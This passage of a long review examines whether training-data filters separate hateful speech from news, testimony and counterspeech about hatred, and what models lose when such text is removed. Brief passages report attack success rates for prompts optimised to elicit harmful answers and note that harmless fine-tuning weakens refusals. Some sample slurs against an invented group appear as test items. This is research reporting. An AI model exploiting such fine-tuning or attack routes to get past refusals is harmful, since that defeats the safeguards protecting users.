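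A correct verdict can also be fragile. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short passages before moral questions, describing things like a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant passages reduced one small model's probability of choosing the right action by over 30% on average. Pleasant and neutral passages reduced it too, so part of the drop probably came from the extra text rather than its mood. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed no significant shift on the two sets of questions about other people's conduct, and newer models may be even steadier. The method is still useful, because a model that can judge altered cases should ignore morally irrelevant changes.

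Tests that grade reasoning come closest to Hills's account. *MoReBench* (2025) evaluates a model's reasoning as well as its conclusion, and allows for more than one moral outlook. Such a test can detect a model that gives the right answer for a bad reason, which a benchmark that grades only verdicts can't. However, a model's written explanation may not be what produced its verdict, even if the explanation is good. The model may have learned what a thoughtful answer looks like without being able to judge the next case. Shaw and colleagues cite several studies that found a gap between the values models state and the values they act on. Julie has the opposite gap, and a test that grades written reasoning would miss what she does well.

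A better test would combine these methods by changing one fact at a time. In one altered version of the mother's testimony, a Dorvan student might paint "Grusks out" on the scenery for a school play about the war. In another, the paint on the family's door might be blue instead of red. A model should change its verdict for the play but not for the blue paint, and it should identify the fact that matters before anyone tells it the answer. Invented peoples make it harder for a model to rely on memorised verdicts, but they can't show what it knows about real groups, so the test would also need cases from history.

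All these questions make it clear that a moral issue is involved, so they don't test Julie's talent for noticing such issues unprompted. Researchers could test for it by giving a model ordinary tasks, such as proofreading the speech about "our grusk problem", and recording whether it mentions the slur.

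## How well filters tell the two apart, and what they remove

A filter can have a low overall error rate and still remove news reports of hatred, so researchers need tests that label speech about harm separately. They have built a few, mostly from single sentences of counterspeech, though one uses whole web pages. Audits of real collections cover far more text, but they sort what filters removed by topic, dialect or the people it names, rather than by whether it is harmful or about harm.

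### Replies that repeat an insult

Gligorić and colleagues tested whether classifiers can tell a hateful statement from a reply to it. They took hateful statements, with replies written by human experts, from two published collections. A third collection paired false claims about COVID-19 vaccines with replies written by social media users and by recruited participants. Two annotators checked a sample of 160 texts and found that every original statement used the harmful language and every reply only mentioned it.

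In the first task, three OpenAI models classified texts as either using hateful language or mentioning it. GPT-4 had the lowest average error, but it mistook 20% of the replies for uses and 4% of the hateful statements for mentions. GPT-3.5 misclassified fewer of the replies (7%) but more of the hateful statements (20%).

In the second task, the models only had to classify a text as hateful or not, which is closer to what a filter does. Gligorić and colleagues also tested several widely used classifiers on this task, including Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity.

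| Classifier | Replies wrongly flagged as hateful | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, trained on the ToxiGen collection | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective, "identity attack" score | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Perspective, "toxicity" score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| RoBERTa hate speech classifier | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

HateBERT flagged 24% of the replies and 22% of the hateful statements, so it told them apart no better than chance. GPT-4 did much better but still missed one in five hateful statements. The sample was small. The percentages imply that it had about 90 replies and that GPT-4 wrongly flagged eight of them.

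GPT-4 made fewer mistakes here than in the first task, so it must have judged harmless some replies that it had classed as uses. The two kinds of mistake were still connected. When Gligorić and colleagues combined hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for uses and 4.5% of those it had recognised as mentions. For hate speech alone, the gap could have been due to chance.

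Human readers usually take quotation marks as a sign that the words are someone else's, but the models made more mistakes on replies that contained them. Among replies to hate speech, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 29% of those with quotation marks and 7% of those without. The 29% represents only two mistakes in about seven replies, but all three OpenAI models showed a gap in the same direction, for misinformation as well as hate speech. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people who quote word for word tend to repeat harsher language because the marks distance them from it. If so, filters are especially likely to misjudge reporters and witnesses, who often have to give the exact words.

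Errors also depended on which group the text was about. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 14% of the replies defending Jews but fewer than 1% of those defending migrants. It caught 98% of the hateful statements about Jews but only 54% of those about migrants. Because it was more likely to flag text about Jews, whether hateful or not, a developer who used it as a filter would lose a larger share of the replies defending Jews and keep a much larger share of the attacks on migrants.

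Gligorić and colleagues also looked at which words appeared in the replies to misinformation that the models got wrong. They conclude that the models made fewer mistakes when a reply strongly condemned its target, with words such as "lies" or "fake". The paper's formal definitions of the two groups of replies imply the opposite, so this result needs checking. If it is right and also holds for hate speech, models are more likely to misclassify the mother's record of what the neighbours painted on her door than a friend's comment that the words are disgusting, because the mother's record contains no condemnation.

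### An instruction that helps

GPT-4 wrongly flagged far fewer replies when Gligorić and colleagues explained the distinction to it. Their longest prompt defined use and mention, stated that quoting hate speech to oppose it is not hateful, gave five worked examples, and asked the model to reason step by step. With this prompt, the share of replies that GPT-4 wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80% to 77.6%. The examples alone reduced the share wrongly flagged to 5.0%, and the explanation alone reduced it to 5.4%.

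The same approach worked less well with GPT-3.5 on misinformation, where it cut wrongly flagged replies by 73% but also lost 27% of the correct detections. It also needs a capable model that writes out its reasoning for every text, so it suits only the doubtful pages that a filter that uses less compute refers to it.

A more basic problem is that the test has no approving quotations. All its harmful texts use the insult and all its harmless ones mention it, so a classifier could get a perfect score by excusing every mention. That classifier would keep the grandson's approving quotation. The prompt refers to the writer's purpose, excusing quotation that serves "to provide a counternarrative", but the test doesn't check whether GPT-4 applied that condition. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that their approach might let through harmful text that takes the form of counterspeech. The test also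 has no neutral news reports, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 would excuse a reporter who quotes a candidate without providing a counternarrative.

### Denunciations that quote hate

An earlier test, *HateCheck*, used much harder sentences. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) first interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate. One complained that when people quote someone to call that person out, "that will get picked up by the system". The researchers then wrote 3,728 short texts of 29 kinds, making the harmless ones by slightly changing hateful ones. Five annotators checked each text.

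Two of the 29 kinds are counterspeech. In 173 texts, the writer quotes hate to denounce it, as in "Statements like 'Dorvans are scum' are deeply hurtful" (the original texts name a real group instead of Dorvans). In another 141, the writer refers to the hate without quoting it, as in "You have to stop calling Dorvans disgusting". A further 133 texts negate a hateful statement, as in "No Dorvan deserves to die".

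Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective, SiftNinja (a commercial product), and two versions of the language model BERT that they trained on different collections of labelled tweets. The table gives the percentage of each kind that the classifiers judged correctly.

| Kind of text | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful texts of every kind | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
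| Denunciations that quote hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Denunciations that refer to hate | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Negated hate | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |

Of the four filters, Perspective caught the largest share of hateful texts, and it also flagged 84% of the denunciations that quote them. SiftNinja flagged only 20% of those denunciations, but it flagged little of anything, including just 9% of the hateful texts. It was therefore more than twice as likely to flag a denunciation that quoted hate as a hateful text.

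Perspective's "identity attack" score was wrong on 84% of the denunciations that quote an insult in this test, but on only 21% of the replies in Gligorić and colleagues' test. The difference is probably mostly due to the texts. Those in the first test average about nine words, and each denunciation contains a complete insult. The expert replies in the second are longer and share only about three consecutive words with the statements they answer. A one-line forum reply that repeats an insult is therefore much more likely to be wrongly flagged than a paragraph arguing against it.

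These results are from 2020 and early 2021, but small models can still fail badly on the same texts. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) tested three small open models on them in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*. The best overall, Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), misclassified 94% of counterspeech like "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!"

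Melis and colleagues also tried adding definitions of hate speech to the prompt. More detailed definitions made Llama-3 worse at recognising harmless texts that resemble hateful ones. A prompt stating that attacks on a person's character or opinions are not hate speech reduced Mistral's errors on such texts from 35% to 23%, but the model then missed more hate speech with disguised spelling.

Instructions can also fail when the text doesn't show whether the speech is harmful. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general language models and four moderation systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed, and compared the results with the judgements of annotators from those groups. No system agreed reliably with the annotators, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding explicit definitions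 changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. A reply that denounces a quotation usually contains evidence of what the writer thinks, but whether a slur is reclaimed may depend on who the writer is.

Even a very simple classifier can learn to tell harmful speech from speech about harm when the evidence is in the text. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) describes a test in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, with 72 sentences that use a misogynistic slur and 72 that condemn its use. The researchers replaced every slur with the same placeholder, so the classifiers had to rely on the surrounding words. The best classifier passed all 72 condemnations but missed 14 of the 72 uses.

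This suggests that older classifiers failed partly because of their training data. Röttger and colleagues think the models they tested would benefit from more examples of counterspeech. But the Hinglish classifiers relied on phrases such as "mat bolo" ("don't say") and "galat" ("wrong"), which a diary, a court record or a news report may not contain.

The strongest current models would probably do much better than any of these. But most training filters are far smaller, so the failures of small models still matter.

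### From sentences to web pages

Developers filter by page, and a single page can contain an insult, an account of who said it and several paragraphs of history. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme for labelling such pages. For each of five kinds of harm, a page is toxic if it promotes or commits the harm, topical if it only discusses it, and safe if it does neither. For hate and violence, topical pages include records of extremist activity, criticism of violent ideologies and educational work against hatred. One example of a topical page is an encyclopedia's history of American riots and protests.

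The scheme's categories do not exactly match the distinction between harmful speech and speech about harm. Topical pages include clinical advice on sexual health, and toxic pages include ordinary pornography. Its description of topical pages also doesn't mention victims' testimony. A sensible annotator would presumably still label the mother's account topical because it promotes nothing, even though it is neither neutral documentation nor an educational campaign.

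To build a test set, the Microsoft researchers started with a million random pages from Common Crawl. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find about 50,000 that might involve one of the five harms, and selected 491 pages for labelling, including some unrelated ones. Two specialists with more than five years' experience labelled each page independently. Their agreement was good, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, but some pages were hard even for them to classify. They discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines.

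Mendu and colleagues then wrote a detailed prompt for applying the scheme with GPT-4o. For each harm, the table shows how many topical and toxic pages the test set contains and how well GPT-4o identified the toxic ones with this prompt.

| Harm | Topical pages | Toxic pages | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 59 | 43 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Ideological harm, such as misinformation | 45 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
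| Sexual content | 40 | 41 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Illegal activities | 29 | 21 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 38 | 12 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Any harm | | | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The prompt identified pornography much more reliably than hatred. On hate and violence, it missed almost four in ten toxic pages, and more than a quarter of the pages it labelled toxic were not toxic. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to "reporting" pages, which describe a hateful or violent incident without justifying or promoting it, as the news report on the candidate's rally does.

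GPT-4o costs too much to run on an entire collection, so Mendu and colleagues used its labels to train HarmFormer, a much smaller classifier with 149 million parameters. On hate and violence, HarmFormer's precision was 0.59 and its recall 0.44, and reporting pages again made up most of its false positives. These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o's labels rather than with the human specialists. GPT-4o, given this prompt, also mislabels some reporting pages, so HarmFormer learned partly from those errors.

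Perspective had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51 for toxic pages of any kind. It works best on short texts, so the researchers split each page into 500-character pieces and used the highest score as the page's score. One quoted insult can therefore determine the score of a long article, even if the rest of the article carefully explains what was wrong with the insult.

The prompt also worked poorly with models the researchers hadn't tuned it for. Recall fell to 0.55 with Google's Gemini 2 Flash and to 0.23 with the smaller Gemma 2. Developers who borrow such a prompt should therefore retest it before using it with a different model.

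### What a filter would take from a million pages

Precision on a test set is a poor guide to how much speech about harm a filter would remove from a real collection, where the proportions are different. Mendu and colleagues used their prompt to label a million pages from each of three collections.

| Collection | Toxic pages | Topical pages |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
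| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

Topical pages are more common in C4 and FineWeb, probably because their filters discard many shopping sites and keep more pages about news, health and law. Carefully filtered collections therefore contain more speech about harm that further filtering could remove.

A million pages of C4 would contain about 21,000 toxic pages and 68,000 topical ones. A filter with the prompt's overall recall of 79% would remove 16,590 of the toxic pages. If it also removed 10% of the topical pages, or 6,800, then 29% of the 23,390 pages removed would be topical. If it removed 20% of them, the share would rise to 45%.

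The topical share of the pages a filter removes is *ep* / (*rt* + *ep*), where *t* and *p* are the shares of toxic and topical pages in the collection, *r* is the filter's recall on toxic pages, and *e* is the share of topical pages it wrongly removes. For C4, topical pages make up half of the removals once *e* reaches about 24%.

Mendu and colleagues don't report an error rate on topical pages, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. With a recall of 0.79 and a precision of 0.87, the prompt would have correctly flagged about 132 toxic pages and wrongly flagged about 20 others. If those 20 were all topical and no page counted under two harms, the error rate would be about 9%, close to the 10% assumed above. The same calculation gives about 16% for hate and violence.

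In C4, 0.3% of pages are toxic in the hate and violence category and 2.8% are topical, so topical pages outnumber toxic ones by more than nine to one. The table shows how this ratio affects the result, using the prompt's 61% recall for that category.

| Per million C4 pages | Toxic pages removed | Topical pages removed | Topical share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five harms, 10% error | 16,590 | 6,800 | 29% |
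| All five harms, 20% error | 16,590 | 13,600 | 45% |
| Hate and violence only, 10% error | 1,830 | 2,800 | 60% |
| Hate and violence only, 20% error | 1,830 | 5,600 | 75% |

A decent filter against hate and violence could therefore remove mostly news, history and counterspeech. The collection would still keep between 80% and 90% of its topical pages in that category. Whether the loss matters depends on what models learn from those pages, and on whether the filter removes some kinds, such as news reports, much more often than others.

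These figures are approximate. The shares of toxic and topical pages come from the same prompt that misclassifies reports as hatred, so the true number of toxic pages may be lower. The calculation also ignores mistakes on the 911,000 safe pages. Still, a filter that removed every page involving any of the five harms, without attempting the distinction, would do far worse, because 76% of its removals would be topical.

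### What C4's blocklist removed

C4's word list came closer to this cruder approach. Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 pages removed by the list into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups were largely sexual, and these held 31% of the pages. Other groups covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. If the sample is representative, the list removed about 20 million pages outside the largely sexual groups.

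Dodge and colleagues then searched for terms related to gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were the most likely to have been removed. They read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Removing such pages is a real loss, but a page about planning a wedding isn't speech about harm, and most of the sampled pages were offensive or sexual.

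The list also affected dialects very unevenly. Dodge and colleagues used a program that estimates which variety of English a text is written in.

| Variety of English | Share of pages removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Other researchers had trained this program on tweets and census data, so it may misjudge some web pages, but the gap is too large to dismiss. C4 contained very little African American English even before filtering. Afterward, the dialect made up only 0.07% of the pages, or about 256,000, which implies that the list removed roughly 185,000 pages written in it.

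Some of these pages may describe racism, but many are probably ordinary conversation that contains a listed word. Dodge and colleagues give the example of a reclaimed slur, which causes less offence when a Black speaker says it. A page like that is neither harmful speech nor speech about harm, so distinguishing between the two would not protect it. A filter would also have to identify pages that don't concern harm.

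Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build collections from the web. Their evidence supports this, but it does not show how many of the removed pages were news reports, testimony or counterspeech. The groups for law and politics probably include some, since a court judgment or a report on sexual violence will almost always use a word on the list. But the researchers grouped pages by vocabulary, and a page that attacks a minority can use mostly the same words as one that defends it.

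### Which people disappear

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters on the same text. They took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from Common Crawl and searched them for people's names. They matched the names to a database of 10.8 million people they had built mainly from Wikidata, and sorted the people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial". The post-colonial group includes people from minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows what share of the mentions each filter removed.

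| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list, used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier, used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check, used for the Pile | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
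| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier trained on pages Reddit users liked | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers generally removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men, although the difference was negligible for Perspective. A sample contained, on average, about 100,000 mentions of men and 27,000 of women, so these filters make an existing imbalance slightly worse. The quality classifiers removed a larger share of the mentions of men, but they are not designed to detect harm.

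Much of the loss is unrelated to speech about harm. Stranisci and Hardmeier looked up the occupations of the people whose names disappeared. Among Western women, the most common was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common in the unfiltered text. The word that the Shutterstock list matched most often was "dick", followed by "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". "Dick" is also a man's name, so the list may have removed a few mentions of men called Dick.

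The HateBase list is meant to catch hate speech, and its five most frequent matches were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". A sentence on the modern web that names a real person and contains the word "slave" is quite likely to be about the history of slavery, in which case the list removes historical writing rather than hate speech. But Stranisci and Hardmeier counted names and words and did not label how the sentences used them, so their results can't confirm this.

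They also found that the classifiers flag different sentences as harmful. FastText flagged 2,649 sentences, Profanity-check flagged 2,155, and Perspective flagged 459. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that FastText did. A developer who replaces one classifier with another may therefore remove a largely different set of sentences while still calling the step "toxicity filtering". Evidence that one filter removes too many news reports doesn't show that another filter does too.

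Researchers could fairly easily measure how much speech about harm a blocklist removes. Dodge and colleagues released C4 with and without the blocklist, so anyone can draw a random sample from the 30 million pages it removed. Annotators could label each page as toxic, topical or safe, and note separately whether it contains reporting, testimony, scholarship or counterspeech. With 500 pages, they could estimate the share of topical pages to within about four percentage points. Mendu and colleagues labelled a million pages of C4, but only pages the blocklist had kept.

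## What models lose when harmful text is removed

Filtering hateful text out of the training data makes a model produce less of it. But in experiments, some filtered models were also worse at recognising abuse, harder to steer away from it or more likely to comply with harmful requests. Most of the filters in these experiments removed speech about harm along with harmful speech, so the results are weaker evidence about the mother's testimony than they first seem.

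### Less abuse but poorer recognition

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text. In the toxicity experiments, they scored every document with Perspective, removed those above a threshold and trained a model on the rest. They did this with a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the blocklist, and with the Pile, which combines web pages with books, academic papers and code. They also tried removing the documents with the lowest toxicity scores instead.

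To measure recognition, they trained each model further on labelled examples of offensive text and tested it on new ones. To measure toxic output, they had each model continue a set of prompts and scored the continuations with Perspective. The table shows the C4 results as percentage changes from the model trained on all of C4.

| Text removed from C4 | Text kept | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text |
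|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.06 | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Pages with a word on the C4 blocklist | 79% | −1.8% | −25.6% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but reduced recognition of toxic text by about 5%. Most of that loss came from examples designed to fool classifiers. On the hardest set, the model's score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. It fell by less than one point on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities. The smaller changes in the table may be noise, since Longpre and colleagues report two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 that differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test.

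Having less text to learn from probably doesn't explain the loss. A quality filter that kept only 46% of C4 improved recognition by 1.8%, although it also made toxic output more common. The researchers did not run a better check, which would have been to train a model on C4 with a random 39% removed.

A bigger obstacle is that the experiment used Perspective to identify toxic documents. Perspective often flags denunciations that quote hate, so the removed text probably included a lot of speech about harm. Books had the highest toxicity scores of any source in the Pile, though they also scored well for quality. Removing them reduced toxic output by 6.2% and recognition of toxicity by 1.3%. A novel full of ugly dialogue can teach a model both what abuse looks like and how people respond to it, and this experiment can't separate the two.

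### How features become entangled

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggested that including harmful text in pretraining might make toxic behaviour easier to suppress afterwards. The argument depends on how models store information.

A model processes text by turning it into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can picture each list as a point in a space with many dimensions, where a feature of the text, such as being in French or being abusive, often corresponds to a direction. Models have more features to represent than the space has dimensions, so some directions must lie close together.

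Li and colleagues measure this closeness as entanglement. If *vᵢ* is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of feature *i*, then the entanglement of that feature is

*Eᵢ* = max |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*|, taken over every other feature *j*.

For arrows of length 1, the product *vᵢ* · *vⱼ* is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 for arrows at right angles and 1 for arrows in the same direction. Features whose arrows point in opposite directions are also entangled, because turning one up turns the other down, so the formula ignores the sign.

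Suppose a model has only two dimensions for three features: toxicity, politics and medicine. It could spread the features evenly, with 60 degrees between their lines, or it could put politics and medicine 20 degrees apart and toxicity almost at right angles to both.

| Arrangement | Toxicity | Politics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Politics and medicine close together | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

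In the even arrangement, a developer who pushes the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them half a unit along the politics direction, which may distort what the model writes about elections. In the other arrangement, the same push moves them only 0.17 units along that direction, but politics and medicine are hard to adjust separately.

Li and colleagues first tested the idea on a tiny four-dimensional model that had to learn 12 simple patterns from three artificial sources. When one source supplied little of the training data, its patterns were more entangled than the others. As that source's share grew, the entanglement of its patterns fell towards the average of about 0.8. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model that rarely encounters it will represent it in a direction close to those of unrelated subjects.

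### Adding 4chan to the training data

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained a series of models using the Olmo-1B design, which has about a billion parameters. They trained every model on the same amount of web text from C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. More 4chan text made the models more toxic but also better at classifying toxic text. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

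The researchers then examined the models' activations using probes, simple classifiers that detect a property of the text from the activations alone. They trained a probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. The probes were trained to distinguish toxic statements from harmless ones, using 8,960 human-labelled texts. On average, they were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the model trained on none. The 4chan model also had more heads with especially accurate probes, which matters because steering works best on those heads.

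A model can get better at detecting abuse without learning what is wrong with it. Li and colleagues listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction. The 4chan model's list included "stupid" and "mock", but also "Jew" and "Jews", and the other model's list included "Gay". A model may detect abuse partly by associating it with the groups that abusive posts often name. That association would also make it more likely to misclassify text that defends those groups, as GPT-3.5 did with replies defending Jews.

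The researchers steered the models with inference-time intervention, which picks the 30 heads with the most accurate probes and shifts their activations away from toxicity as the model generates text. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with one trained with 10% 4chan. Toxicity is Perspective's score, from 0 to 100, for the models' continuations of ToxiGen prompts. Prediction error on ordinary web text shows how much steering damages the model in general.

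| Steering | Toxicity, no 4chan | Prediction error, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Prediction error, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it, but much less toxic when both were steered. Steered models were least toxic when 4chan made up 10% of the pretraining text. Toxicity rose with larger shares but stayed below that of the model trained without 4chan.

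Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more, so the fairest comparison is between settings with similar prediction error. The 4chan model with weak steering scored 16.3, at an error of 2.65. The other model needed medium steering to reach 28.3, at an error of 2.72. But on a second set of prompts, the same two settings scored 20.1 and 20.4, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the prompts.

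Adding 4chan data also helped other methods, but unevenly. Direct preference optimisation, a form of post-training that teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, left toxicity at 38.9 without 4chan data and 27.5 with 10%. Training on example conversations left it at 39.3 and 37.6, hardly a difference. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts optimised to produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks worked on 46% of prompts for the model trained without 4chan data and 38.5% for the model trained with it, a gap of 15 prompts that could be due to chance.

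*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), which uses a different method, also suggests that developers can suppress harmful output separately from other abilities. When the parameters most involved in producing harmful answers were deleted, the models stopped giving coherent harmful answers but kept most of their general ability. Deleting parameters involved in factual knowledge, by contrast, damaged harmful generation too. The experiment didn't vary the training data, so it can't show which kinds of text make this separation possible.

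Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment tested the effect of adding harmful speech to C4, so it does not specifically support keeping testimony and news reports. Mendu and colleagues estimate that C4 already had about three times as many pages that discuss harm as pages that promote or commit it. The model trained without 4chan had therefore probably been trained on many accounts of hatred, yet it was still harder to steer. If this result holds more widely, it is a reason to keep both harmful speech and speech about harm, and gives filters no reason to distinguish between them.

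The researchers' toxicity measure also limits what their results can show about moral understanding. Perspective can give high toxicity scores to criticism of hatred as well as to hatred itself, so a steered model could get a low score by avoiding the subject.

### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried replacing harmful text with safer text on the same subjects. They built a model with 1.7 billion parameters and scored the web text used to train it from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). They took the higher of two classifiers' scores for each text because they preferred flagging harmless text to missing unsafe text.

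| Score | Typical content | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No violence, profanity or references to illegal activities | Kept as it was |
| 1 to 3 | Ranges from mild profanity to group insults and brief mentions of crime or self-harm | Rewritten as educational text |
| 4 and 5 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, threats and hate speech | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |

Recontextualisation means rewriting harmful text as an account that explains what is wrong with it. Maini and colleagues had Meta's language model LLaMA-3.1-8B rewrite texts with scores of 1 to 3 in formats for middle school students, including podcasts, textbook chapters and conversations between a parent and child. They told the model to keep the central ideas, explain why those ideas were sensitive and make every sentence safe to read on its own.

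For the worst texts, a language model wrote conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses and explains why. It then rewrote these conversations as moral education texts, which resemble articles on an educational website and focus on the ethical principle instead of the request.

The researchers also inserted a marker, called a harmfulness tag, at random places in unsafe passages so that the model would learn to predict the marker near harmful content. When the model later writes an answer, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker.

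All the models then received the same kind of post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards, they all refused almost every harmful request in four standard tests. Maini and colleagues next fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which is harmless in itself but can weaken a model's refusals. The table shows each model's attack success rate after this fine-tuning, which is the share of harmful requests it complied with.

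| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% |
| Only texts with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten texts | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education texts | 20.0% |
| The same, plus harmfulness tags and the search procedure | about 8% |

When the researchers introduced the tags only in post-training, the rate was about 30%, so their timing made a large difference.

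Training on the safest text alone produced the most compliant model. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model never having seen unsafe patterns and so not learning how to respond to them. But filtering by their scoring scale also removes speech about harm. A brief mention of a crime scores 3 even if the writer condemns it, and the scale has no exception for quotation or reporting. The news report about the candidate's rally would almost certainly be missing from the safest text. Because the filter removed both harmful speech and speech about harm, losing either could have caused the rise from 38.8% to 43.8%.

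A model can also learn to refuse requests on a subject it knows little about. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases from the training text and then taught the model to refuse medical questions. It refused them at twice the rate of an unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests more often. A model trained on text with whole medical documents removed did much worse and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

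Rathi and Radford think the first model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Its poor ability to tell neurology from infectious disease supports this explanation. This method wouldn't work for abuse, because a model that has never read an insult about vermin will still have read about rats. Rathi and Radford's result also shows that a model can refuse reliably without knowing why a request is dangerous, so refusal rates are poor evidence of moral understanding.

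### What the rewritten text changes

The drop from 43.8% to 33.6% is the best evidence so far that accounts of harm are useful once a filter has removed the originals. However, the example Maini and colleagues use raises a problem. The original, a caption from an online picture gallery, identifies the picture as a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, describes how the bodies of three black victims appear in it, and adds that Americans often bought such postcards as souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks about an old picture, and a parent explains that lynchings were connected to racism and a lack of respect for people who are different.

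The original caption is already speech about harm. It praises nobody, and it mentions that people bought these pictures as souvenirs. The published part of the rewritten conversation adds an explicit moral explanation but leaves out Duluth, 1920 and the trade in souvenirs. Knowing about that trade would help a reader understand how openly people celebrated these murders. The rule that every sentence must be safe by itself probably discourages quotation too.

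The rewritten text may also have helped for reasons unrelated to its subject. LLaMA-3.1-8B had already gone through post-training, so the new model may have picked up some of its tendency toward refusal and caution from the text it rewrote. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) suggests a similar problem in an experiment with very small models. Rewriting toxic sentences reduced bias less than dropping them did. The reduction was surprisingly small, perhaps because the rewriting model added its own style and biases to the text. To separate these explanations, Maini and colleagues would have needed to train another model on the safest text plus news reports, histories and testimony in their original form.

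Moral education reduced the attack success rate by 5.1 points, compared with 10.2 for the rewritten text and 8.5 for refusals, so the results don't support the researchers' claim that it brought the largest gain. They added each kind of text on top of the previous ones, so moral education might have helped more or less if they had added it first.

They further suggest that moral education moves a model from following rules to reasoning. That may be true, but they measured how often models complied with harmful requests, and a model could score a perfect 0% without any reasoning by answering "No" every time. They did check that their models still answered 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, and found no clear loss of helpfulness. Neither test required a model to explain why something is wrong or to judge an altered case.

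### When a model first reads about harm

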